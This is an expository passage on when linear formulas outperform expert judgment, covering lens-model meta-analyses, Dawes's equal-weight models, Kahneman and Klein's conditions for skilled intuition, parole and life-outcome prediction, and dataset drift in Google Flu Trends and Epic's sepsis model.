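Dawes (1979) wrote in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that he knew of one published exception to the success of these models, Libby's study of loan officers. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly and the models of them 72 per cent. Libby found that 77 per cent of the officers did better than their models. Goldberg later noticed that many of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, so a few extreme firms could distort the weights. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios, the result reversed,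 and 72 per cent of the models did better than the officers.

### Estimates from many tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper covers 259 task settings from 78 papers. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249.) On average, *G* was .81, *R*ₑ .79, *R*ₛ .80 and *C* .05. The judges' accuracy averaged .55, and models of the judges would have averaged .64. These tasks were far more predictable than Goldberg's. The field studies were nearly as predictable as the laboratory studies (average *R*ₑ of .76 against .80), so the difference is not explained by the large share of laboratory studies, which made up 208 of the settings.

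The models' advantage was .11 over novices but only .01 over experts. The experts were not noticeably more accurate than the novices, and the experts' linear policies matched the outcome less well, with a *G* of .68 against .83. But their *C* was much higher, at .17 against .03, so some of what a linear model would discard as noise was useful. Replacing these experts with models of themselves would have removed about as much knowledge as error. However, the two groups mostly worked on different tasks. When Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences in predictability and in *C*, the experts were more consistent than the novices, and their linear policies matched the outcome about equally well.

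Kaufmann and colleagues chose tasks closer to ordinary working conditions, leaving out any in which the judges could learn from feedback during the study. This gave them 31 studies and 49 tasks, with an average accuracy of .39. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, used 52 tasks to measure the gain from replacing judges with models of themselves. This is usually called "bootstrapping", but it is unrelated to the statistical method of resampling. The table combines the two sets of results, so the last column does not come from exactly the same tasks as the others.

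| Domain | Accuracy, *r*ₐ | Match, *G* | Predictability, *R*ₑ | Consistency, *R*ₛ | Gain from models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | .40 | .61 | .67 | .81 | .00 |
| Business | .50 | .66 | .71 | .81 | .02 |
| Education | .39 | .73 | .70 | .73 | .11 |
| Psychology | .22 | .38 | .68 | .79 | .14 |

Predictability is almost the same in all four domains, and consistency varies only a little. Psychology stands out for its low *G*. The psychological tasks included forecasting violence by patients and prisoners and detecting lies from polygraph charts. The cues carried information about these outcomes, and the judges used them fairly steadily, but the weights they gave the cues had little to do with how well each one predicted the outcome.

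The ranking of domains is less reliable than it looks in the table. Students raised the business average a lot, including one group whose sales forecasts correlated .98 with actual sales. Business experts averaged .36, below the doctors. In psychology, much of the gain from using models is due to a single study with eight students, and the gain over experts was only .03.

Models beat judges in 42 of the 52 tasks, and the average gain across all tasks was .07 (confidence interval .01 to .13). The gain was .12 over novices and .03 over experts, close to what Karelaia and Hogarth had found. In most individual domains, the interval included zero.

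Kaufmann and colleagues put the average gain much higher, at .23, after correcting for measurement error in the judgments and the outcomes. In medicine, the correction raised the gain from .01 to .36. Such corrections estimate how strongly two things would be related if researchers could measure both perfectly, and Kaufmann and colleagues had to borrow or assume a reliability figure for studies that did not report one. A hospital that replaced its doctors' forecasts with models of the doctors would have to work with imperfect records, so the uncorrected gain is probably a better guide to what it would see.

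### Equal weights

Dawes showed that finding the right weights is often not essential, even if wrong weights reduce judges' accuracy more than inconsistency does. He called a linear model "proper" if its weights were chosen to fit the outcomes as closely as possible, and "improper" otherwise. Improper models include a model of the judge, a formula that gives every cue the same weight, and a formula with random weights.

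Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had compared these methods on data from five studies. For the random models, they fixed the direction of each cue's effect (better test scores should raise the forecast, for example) and drew the size of its weight at random. They did this 10,000 times for each study and averaged the results. The table shows the correlations between forecasts and outcomes.

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
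|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

Equal weights beat the judges and the models of the judges every time. They also beat fitted weights on the grades and the faculty ratings. This is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be, because the judges in the second and third rows forecast the grades of the same 90 students. In the fourth row, the judges' figure of .19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the admissions committee had kept changing its rating scale.

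Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights, or better, in four of the five rows. This raises doubts about the explanation, put forward by Goldberg and others, that models of judges work because they capture an expert's sound policy and remove the noise. The experts may have contributed little more to the models than the direction of each cue, which many people without their training would have got right.

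The size of the weights matters so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases in much the same way. Suppose *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated cues on a common scale, and the best formula, 2*X* + *Y*, correlates .50 with the outcome. The equal-weight formula, *X* + *Y*, correlates .95 with the best formula. This correlation is its *G*, so its accuracy is .95 × .50, or about .47. Even *X* + 2*Y*, which reverses the weights, has a *G* of .80 and an accuracy of .40. Decision researchers call this a "flat maximum" because large changes near the best weights make little difference to accuracy. A judge can therefore have a fairly high *G* while being wrong about which cue matters more, so the average of .81 in Karelaia and Hogarth's data is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems.

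Fitted weights are also prone to overfitting. Dawes estimated that they need up to 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights. Equal weights did better in the grade forecasts, which had 90 students and ten cues, or nine cases per cue. Fitted weights did clearly better on the MMPI data, which had 861 patients and 11 scales, or 78 cases per cue.

Equal weighting works only if one knows the direction of each cue and puts the cues on a common scale. In the example above, subtracting *Y* instead of adding it would reduce the formula's accuracy from .47 to .16. At the time, serious applicants to graduate school had admission test scores between about 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3 and 4, so adding the raw numbers would have given the grades almost no influence.

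The cues should not be negatively correlated with one another either. If *X* and *Y* have a correlation of .5, the equal-weight formula matches the best one even more closely, at .98. If their correlation is −.8, the match falls to .71, and accuracy falls from .47 to .35. When one cue tends to be high where the other is low, the two largely cancel out in an equal-weight sum, and the result depends heavily on how much weight each gets.

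The choice of cues still matters. Giving equal weight to all 11 MMPI scales produced a correlation of .34. Goldberg's 1965 rule uses only five of the scales, also weighted equally apart from sign, and reached .44, nearly as high as the best linear formula. Dawes and Corrigan argue that the skill lies in picking the right variables, which then only need to be added up.

A formula does not make weak cues strong. When Dawes compared the admissions committee's correlation of about .2 with a formula's .4, a dean replied that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes pointed out that the formula accounted for 16 per cent of the variation and the committee for 4. He also questioned whether anyone could predict the other 84 per cent. The applicants were all bright people of about 20, and their careers would depend partly on luck, such as which colleagues they happened to work with. A low correlation may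 mean either that a better method exists or that the available cues cannot predict much more.

### The Hodgkin's disease study

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, shows how experts can identify features that predict an outcome and still forecast it poorly. Three pathologists rated nine features of biopsy slides from 193 patients, all of whom later died, and then rated the overall severity of the disease on each slide. According to Dawes, the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. But the pathologists' ratings of the separate features did predict survival when Einhorn combined them in a regression equation.

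The equation depended on the pathologists' ratings of the slides, and making those ratings required training in recognising abnormal cells under a microscope. Dawes took the study as support for the general view that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it.

Making the pathologists more consistent would not have helped. Kaufmann and Wittmann calculated that models of the pathologists would have been no more accurate than the pathologists (a difference of −.01). The accuracy of such a model is *G* × *R*ₑ, and the features did have some predictive value, so *G* must have been close to zero. The pathologists combined the features in a way that was almost unrelated to survival, and better weights could come only from records of when the patients died.

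The study has two limits. First, if the pathologists were rating the severity of the disease, as Dawes puts it, they were not quite predicting survival, which is what Einhorn scored them on. Survival also depends on age and treatment, so a pathologist might reasonably call a disease severe without expecting an early death. Second, with nine ratings and 193 patients, a regression would appear to account for about 5 per cent of the variation in survival by chance alone. The study is therefore better evidence that the overall ratings failed to predict survival than that the equation predicted it well.

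### Coding, outcomes and addition

All of these formulas require someone to turn the relevant facts into numbers. Einhorn's pathologists did this themselves, and in many laboratory studies the researchers did it for the participants. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average *C* of .13 where judges had to find or infer the cues themselves, compared with .03 where researchers supplied them. They think the judges were using information the researchers had not included in their equations. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who worked out the cues themselves were also more accurate (.62) than judges who were given them (.46).

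One can build some of these formulas without data on the criterion. Goldberg proposed models of judges for cases where outcomes are scarce, such as that of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who assesses callers by telephone and only occasionally finds out what happened to them. One can also build an equal-weight formula without outcomes. But without them nobody can calculate *G* or *R*ₑ, so nobody can tell whether a model of the psychologist would be slightly better than the psychologist, as it was for Goldberg's typical clinician, or worthless, as it was for Einhorn's pathologists.

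Equal weights can also settle a dispute in which there is no outcome to predict. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted to change their ammunition, and civil liberties groups objected. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered in a bullet, and identified three considerations: its power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each one. The policymakers could not agree on how much each consideration should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally, and the city council accepted the bullet with the best score. The equal weights were a compromise between people with different priorities, and no later record could show that they were correct, the way students' grades can show that a forecasting formula works.

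Finally, the cues must have roughly additive effects, so that a higher value on one cue always predicts a higher outcome, or always a lower one, whatever the values of the other cues. In the ellipse experiment, participants learned to estimate values that the experimenters had calculated by multiplying pairs of features, such as size and greyness, and adding the products. Adding the features themselves still gave a correlation of .97 with the true values, because the values rose whenever any feature did. People can often recode a cue that doesn't behave this way. Very high and very low body temperatures are both dangerous, for instance, so the sum can use the distance from normal temperature instead.

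A weighted sum cannot capture some relations. Suppose that either of two drugs relieves a symptom but that they cancel each other out, and that equal numbers of patients take neither drug, only the first, only the second, or both. Neither drug is then correlated with relief across the patients, so *R*ₑ is zero and no weighted sum of the two predicts relief. A pharmacist who knows about the interaction would predict every case correctly. The pharmacist's *R*ₛ would also be zero, despite perfect consistency, and all of the pharmacist's accuracy would come from *C*. A formula with an interaction term could do just as well, but someone would first have to suspect the interaction or have enough recorded cases to discover it.

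## Predictable environments: what experts need and what formulas need

When the available cues are only weakly related to the outcome, neither an expert nor a formula can predict it well. The lens model expresses this limit as *R*ₑ. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, use the strength of the relation between cues and outcome to work out when one can trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman was known for experiments that exposed flaws in intuitive judgment, and Klein for studies of firefighters and other professionals whose intuition seemed to work. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Their answer describes what a person needs to become skilled. They discuss separately which tasks experts perform better than formulas, and give a different answer to that question.

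### How intuition becomes skilled

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory that provides the answer. For intuition to produce good judgments, the environment must contain valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. They define a high-validity environment as one with stable relationships between "objectively identifiable cues" and later events, or between cues and the results of possible actions.

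In a 1986 study, Klein and two colleagues found that fire company commanders under time pressure usually thought of only one course of action, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders drew on more than a decade of experience to recognise the situation, came up with a plausible action and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan or, if that was too hard, went on to the next most plausible one. This works because fires are fairly regular. A building about to collapse very probably shows some sign beforehand, and an experienced commander has seen many fires and thought through many more. That experience helps much less in a skyscraper fire where the structure's heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged.

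Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied another example, nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew, so the researchers asked them about particular incidents and put together a list of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later study confirmed the findings at another hospital and led to a training programme. Kahneman and Klein give no rate of false alarms, so it is hard to say how accurate the nurses were overall. But the babies evidently showed early signs that the nurses had learned to recognise.

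An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. Poker counts as a high-validity environment because a good player can identify favourable bets, even though many of those bets lose. In Kahneman and Klein's view, predicting the future price of an individual share has close to zero validity, because the current price would already reflect any public information that could predict it.

### Skilled experts can still lose to a formula

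Researchers like Klein usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinions, and the best practitioners set the standard for the rest. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition compare experts with a formula that makes the best possible use of the same information. This is a much harder test, and a clinician who is clearly better than a novice can fail it. Chess masters are among the most skilled experts ever studied, yet a computer beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a 1997 match.

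Someone can pass the easier test without being able to predict anything. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently and eloquently about the stars. They therefore reserve "expertise" for knowledge that leads to superior, reproducible performance.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms do significantly better than people in environments where validity is either low or very high. When validity is low, people have trouble detecting weak regularities and applying them consistently, and statistical analysis does both better. When it is very high, people know what to do and nearly always do it, but their attention occasionally lapses. Kahneman and Klein's example is automatic transport in airports. If a human driver handled 99.9 per cent of 100,000 station stops correctly and an automatic system handled 99.99 per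 cent, the driver would make 100 mistakes and the system would make ten.

Firefighting and neonatal nursing fall between these extremes. Kahneman and Klein think experts in such fields have earned some trust, but they do not claim that these experts would beat a formula, and the studies they cite did not compare the fire commanders or the nurses with one.

Their explanation of the low-validity cases, that algorithms outperform people because they are more consistent, probably gives too much weight to consistency. They cite Goldberg's models of clinicians as the most dramatic evidence, but Goldberg's clinicians lost more accuracy through wrong weights than through inconsistency, so the clinicians' main difficulty was knowing which of the weak cues mattered.

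### The requirements for a formula

Kahneman and Klein give a separate list of five conditions for building and using an algorithm: confidence that the list of variables is adequate, a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and a low likelihood that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. The table compares these with their conditions for skilled intuition.

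| | Skilled intuition | A working formula |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the cues | Fairly strong | Weak cues can be enough |
| Knowledge of the cues | The expert need not be able to name them | Someone must list them and be confident that the list is adequate |
| Outcomes | Rapid, unambiguous feedback to the expert | A reliable, measurable criterion |
| Experience | Long practice | A body of similar cases |
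| Cost | Not on the list | Benefits that justify building the formula |
| Change | Relationships stable enough to learn | Low likelihood that changing conditions make the formula obsolete |

The lists overlap because experts and formulas both need some regularity and some record of outcomes. The main differences are in the first two rows. A formula can use cues too weak for a person to notice, but only if somebody has recorded them. An expert can use a cue that nobody has written down, but it has to be strong enough to learn from experience.

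A task can therefore meet the conditions for expert skill but not those for a formula, or the reverse. Fire commanders have strong cues and plenty of practice, but a formula to replace them would require the same variables recorded at many similar fires and an agreed measure of how well each one went. In lending, by contrast, a bank has thousands of similar loans on file and a clear outcome to predict, but few borrowers default, and Kahneman and Klein regard identifying them as a low-validity task. Algorithms have largely taken over decisions on personal loans, and Kahneman and Klein consider the results fairer, faster and cheaper.

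Experts and formulas both do well at some tasks, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature, and badly at others, such as forecasting political events many years ahead. Poor performance by experts is therefore not enough to show that a formula would do well. Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts' probability judgments are often invalid when they lack relevant background data or feedback on outcomes. A lack of background data would usually limit a formula's accuracy too.

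### Parole in Pennsylvania

Predicting how Pennsylvania prisoners will behave on parole is a good example of a low-validity task. *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* (Carroll, Wiener and colleagues, 1982) followed 838 prisoners for a year after release. It compared seven judgments, including the interviewers' ratings of each prisoner's prospects and risk of future crime, with four outcomes, such as a new conviction or absconding. No judgment significantly predicted any outcome, and the largest correlation was .06.

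The formula did better, with a correlation of .22, but it made no more correct predictions than assuming that every parolee would succeed. About 25.5 per cent of the parolees failed, and a correlation that low would give the formula's risk estimates a standard deviation of only about 10 percentage points. Hardly anyone's estimated risk would reach 50 per cent, so the best guess for nearly every parolee would be success. The formula could still help the board to rank parolees. A parolee one standard deviation above the average would have an estimated risk of about 35 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for one a standard deviation below it, and this difference might matter in deciding whom to supervise closely.

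The .22 figure comes from the same parolees the board's researchers used to build the formula, so it may be slightly too high. However, a nine-item scale for federal parolees reached about .3 in both its original sample and a new one, so modest prediction seems possible.

Interviewers relied heavily on prisoners' behaviour in prison. Carroll and colleagues found that bad behaviour was related to breaking parole rules but not to committing new crimes. They also warn that some of the ratings may not have been genuine forecasts. The board used parole to maintain prison discipline, so an interviewer might have decided to refuse a prisoner parole for misconduct and then given a poor prognosis to match.

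Other features of the study made prediction harder for both the formula and the interviewers. Some of the prisoners with the worst ratings were never paroled in Pennsylvania, so they were not in the follow-up. The police do not catch everyone who reoffends, and a parole officer may watch some parolees more closely than others. Extra supervision and treatment could also have hidden differences in risk by helping the riskiest parolees, though Carroll and colleagues saw little evidence that such programmes worked. These problems could explain why both correlations were low, but they do not easily explain why the formula did better than the interviewers.

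### The Fragile Families Challenge

A richer set of data than these three variables might have predicted the parolees' behaviour better. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well rich data and modern methods could predict other life outcomes. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave teams of researchers data on 4,242 families who had had a child in a large American city around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables for each family, collected through interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and the age of nine. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for others. These outcomes included the child's grade average, whether the family had been evicted and whether the child's main carer had lost a job.

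A total of 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using machine learning. Salganik and colleagues scored them with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every family the average. The best scores were about .2 for grades and material hardship and about .05 for the other four outcomes. A score of .05 corresponds to a correlation of about .22, the same as for the parole formula. The predictions of Sarbin's clerk accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the men's grades using only two cues, though the clerk was predicting a few months ahead and the teams were predicting six years ahead.

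The best entries were only somewhat better than a simple formula with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, education and marital status. The fourth was a measure of the outcome, or of something close to it, taken when the child was nine. An expert in the field had chosen the four variables, which fits Dawes and Corrigan's view that the skill lies in knowing what to look at.

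The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, from household income to how often a teenager ate breakfast on school days. They trained up to 15,160 models per outcome. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable outcomes, the complex methods typically did little better than a very simple one. The study used 2,121 families and well-established methods, so larger samples or newer methods might give better predictions.

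It is tempting to read these scores as a measure of the ceiling on prediction, but they only show that the ceiling is at least that high. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, make this clearer by splitting the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

average squared error = average of Var(*Y* | *X*) + average of (*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²

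Here *Y* is the outcome, *X* is the full set of cues and *f*(*X*) is the prediction. Var(*Y* | *X*) measures how much outcomes differ among people with identical cues. Lundberg and colleagues call this part irreducible error, because no method can remove it without changing the task, for example by adding cues. The other part, learning error, is the distance between the prediction and the true average for people with those cues. The same split applies to a human expert's predictions.

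Learning error could be large in the Challenge. The teams had outcomes for only 2,121 families to learn from, but they had 12,942 variables. Even if each variable had only two values, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth, so a poor choice of method is unlikely to explain their failure. But they all had the same small sample, so a larger one might have helped all of them.

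Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to look for irreducible error. In many of these families, a child's grades had been much higher or lower than the best model predicted. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy called Charles had a grade average of 1.75 when the model predicted 3.15. He attended an online school, and in the term that counted he had been working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. The death of Bella's father and Charles's time in the basement both came after the age of nine, so no survey at that age could have recorded them.

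Other facts already existed but were missing from the data, such as an elderly neighbour who got one girl ready for school every morning. The interviews revealed no small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Such stories are easier to tell once the outcome is known, and many children who lose a parent do not start failing at school. Still, they show how much of a child's later life the survey could not have contained. The Challenge did not test whether a teacher or social worker who knew the families would have predicted better, so it is evidence only about the limits of prediction from those variables.

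### Different tasks within one profession

In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers, who tended to find that experts made flawed judgments, had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology. Cognitive scientists, who tended to find experts highly competent, had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the things experts judge do not change.

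Shanteau found evidence of good performance among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The table lists the task features that Shanteau associated with good and poor performance.

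| Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|
| What the expert judges stays the same | What the expert judges changes |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they see | Experts disagree about it |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | No feedback |
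| Objective analysis possible | Only subjective analysis possible |
| Problems that divide into parts | Problems that do not |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

Several of the professions with poor performance, including clinical psychologists, admissions officers and personnel selectors, regularly appear in comparisons with formulas. The pooled analyses therefore draw heavily on fields where experts have the most trouble becoming skilled. A formula might still outperform a grain inspector, but the evidence for expecting this would have to come from studies of grain inspection.

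Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists of professions because they do well at some of their tasks and badly at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Pennsylvania's parole interviewers could not predict who would reoffend, but among the 88 parolees convicted of new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of how violent each might be correlated .27 with the seriousness of the crime.

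A small change in the question can turn a predictable task into an unpredictable one. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can estimate the value of a company's shares from its earnings and the market's usual ratio of price to earnings. But predicting whether the price will rise is nearly impossible, because other skilled analysts have already acted on the same information. An analyst who is good at valuing companies may feel just as confident predicting changes in their share prices.

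Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because people cannot easily tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments barely predicted how candidates performed, but he still felt certain about each new case. The experts Klein studied seemed better at recognising the limits of their knowledge. Structural engineers, for instance, often refer questions to someone who knows the material better. Kahneman and Klein suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes help people in such professions learn where their competence ends.

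### Judging validity independently

Validity can explain why some experts succeed and others fail only if it can be judged without looking at how the experts did. Kahneman and Klein's definition allows this because it refers only to the relationship between cues and outcomes. Their argument about share prices does not rely on any expert's record, and neither does the argument that a burning building is likely to show signs of weakness before it collapses. However, they do not always apply the definition this way.

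Their argument about political forecasting is more circular. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein take this consistent failure as a sign that the environment is at fault and the task is impossible. They also ask how anyone could have foreseen the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. This gives some independent reason to think that large historical events depend on chance, but the experts' failure cannot be the evidence for low validity if low validity is also the explanation for their failure.

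Experts can also fail when useful cues exist. Pennsylvania's interviewers had almost no success predicting which parolees would fail, while a formula had a little. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would do well, but they often overlooked important variables and paid too much attention to a player's appearance. Kahneman and Klein discuss the scouts, yet maintain that people with enough experience and rapid feedback will find simple, valid cues unless the feedback misleads them. Experts' success is better evidence than their failure about whether useful cues exist. If nurses really can detect infections early, rather than just raising the alarm about every baby, the babies must be showing some sign.

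Kahneman and Klein also apply more than one standard of validity. They consider loan decisions a low-validity task because defaults are rare, but a rare event can be easy to predict if it has a clear warning sign. They consider poker a high-validity game because good bets pay off in the long run, although the cards a player can see may be a poor guide to who will win a particular hand. A lender's good bets also pay off over many loans, so lending would be a high-validity task by the standard they apply to poker.

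The lens model offers a more independent measure of validity, because researchers can calculate *R*ₑ from cues and outcomes without using the judges' forecasts. The evidence from it is mixed. Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges in field studies were more consistent when outcomes were more predictable, as one would expect if people learn better in regular environments. But in the tasks that Kaufmann and colleagues collected, judges were much less accurate in psychology than in medicine, even though outcomes were equally predictable in both. Low validity cannot explain that difference, though poorer opportunities to learn might. Researchers would have to measure those opportunities separately too, because otherwise they could attribute any expert's failure to whichever of the two conditions nobody had measured.

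Some of Shanteau's task features raise a similar problem. Experts may have good decision aids and agree about what they see because their subject is already well understood.

Measuring *R*ₑ requires a list of cues, a criterion and a set of recorded cases, which are most of what one needs to build a formula. Nobody can calculate *R*ₑ for work such as commanding a fire company, where many of the cues are in the commander's head. One can only ask whether there is a good causal reason to expect warning signs and whether the commander's past decisions have turned out well.

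## Stable relations between cues and outcomes

Even a carefully measured *R*ₑ describes only the cases used to measure it. Anyone who applies a formula to new cases assumes that the cues still predict the outcome as they did before. The relation is stable if the probability of the outcome given the cues, P(*Y* | *X*), is the same when people use the formula as when they fitted it.

Drift is a change, after a formula is fitted, in the relation between cues and outcomes or in the mix of cases, P(*X*). *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses the broader term "dataset shift" for cases where a system performs worse because the data it receives in use differ from the data used to develop it. The term includes mismatches caused by moving a formula to a different hospital. Other causes the paper mentions include a new set of diagnostic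 codes, a merger that brings in rural patients, and payment rules that lead doctors to record sepsis more often.

### A changed mix and a changed relation

Suppose a rail company wants to predict which of its 1,000 regular customers will travel into the city on a particular Tuesday. Half of them work in offices there and half are retired. In the company's records, 70 per cent of office workers and 10 per cent of retired people travel on a typical Tuesday. The company therefore predicts that every office worker will travel and no retired person will. The table compares this rule with guessing that nobody will travel.

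| | Office workers who travel | Retired people who travel | Rule correct | Constant guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the company made the rule | 70% | 10% | 80% | 60% |
| Changed mix (800 office workers, 200 retired) | 70% | 10% | 74% | 42% |
| Changed relation (500 of each) | 5% | 10% | 47.5% | 92.5% |

In the second row, accuracy drops because there are now more office workers, who are harder to predict, but the rule is still the best one available with this cue. In the third row, the city's employers have switched to remote work. Being an office worker used to make a journey more likely and now makes it less likely, so the rule does far worse than the constant guess.

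Whether a change counts as a change in the mix of customers or in the relation between cues and outcomes depends on which cues the company records. A shift in something unrecorded looks like a change in that relation. If the company had also recorded whether each customer's employer allowed remote work, the third row might show only a change in the mix, with more customers working for such employers and behaving as such people always had.

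Stability is different from predictability, though Kahneman and Klein's definition of a high-validity environment includes both. A weak relation between cues and outcomes can be stable, as it seemed to be for the federal parole scale, and a strong one can stop holding. Ordinary cross-validation gives little warning of such a change because its test cases come from the same period as the cases used to fit the model.

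### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were related to flu. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that its developers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and combined them in a linear formula, which they fitted to data from 2003 to 2007. On new data from 2007 and 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of .97 with the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

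In 2009 Google Flu Trends failed to predict the outbreak of swine flu. Google expanded the formula to about 160 variables, and the new version overestimated flu-related doctor visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50 per cent. After two more updates, Google closed the service in 2015.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses last week's share of flu-related doctor visits, the latest the CDC has reported, as its estimate for this week. The rule has one variable and no parameters to fit. From March 2007 to August 2015, it was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google by 0.38. With the CDC's initial figures instead of its revised ones, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The rule needs the CDC's network of reporting doctors, and it gives its estimate only on Friday, when the week is nearly over. Google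 updated its estimates daily, so it could offer a rough figure sooner.

Google's flu predictions failed because of both overfitting and drift. The developers searched millions of terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, and some of the matches tracked winter rather than flu, such as searches about high-school basketball, which the developers removed by hand. Such terms predict flu well as long as it arrives in winter, but swine flu spread in the summer. Search behaviour also changed. News reports led healthy people to look up flu, and Google began suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses, which probably added to the flu-related traffic.

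The searches still contained useful information. In an earlier comparison, a regularly updated model that combined Google's estimates with older CDC reports had an average error of 0.23 points, against 0.31 for a model using the CDC reports alone and 0.49 for Google's estimates alone. This suggests that Google erred by relying on the search formula by itself and correcting it too rarely.

### The Epic sepsis model

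Epic Systems, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

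Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their hospital in 2018 and 2019. According to Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, the area under the curve was .63 (.5 is random guessing), compared with the .76 to .83 Epic had reported. The model raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays and still missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis.

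Drift does not explain the whole gap. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, and one of the researchers calls this definition imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but does not say that Epic's analysis was wrong. The model's performance also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with results from .47, slightly worse than chance, to .83.

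The pandemic caused drift in the stricter sense. In April 2020 the Michigan hospital switched off the alerts after nurses complained of too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, explain that COVID-19 had fundamentally changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9 per cent three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21 per cent three weeks after it. The researchers think cancelled operations and sicker patients can explain this. Cancellations alone cannot, because the share would have risen only to 14 per cent even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert. The remaining patients must have been sicker, or had more of the signs the model uses to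 predict sepsis, or both. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, and a count of alerts cannot distinguish a change in the mix of patients from a change in the relation between the cues and sepsis.

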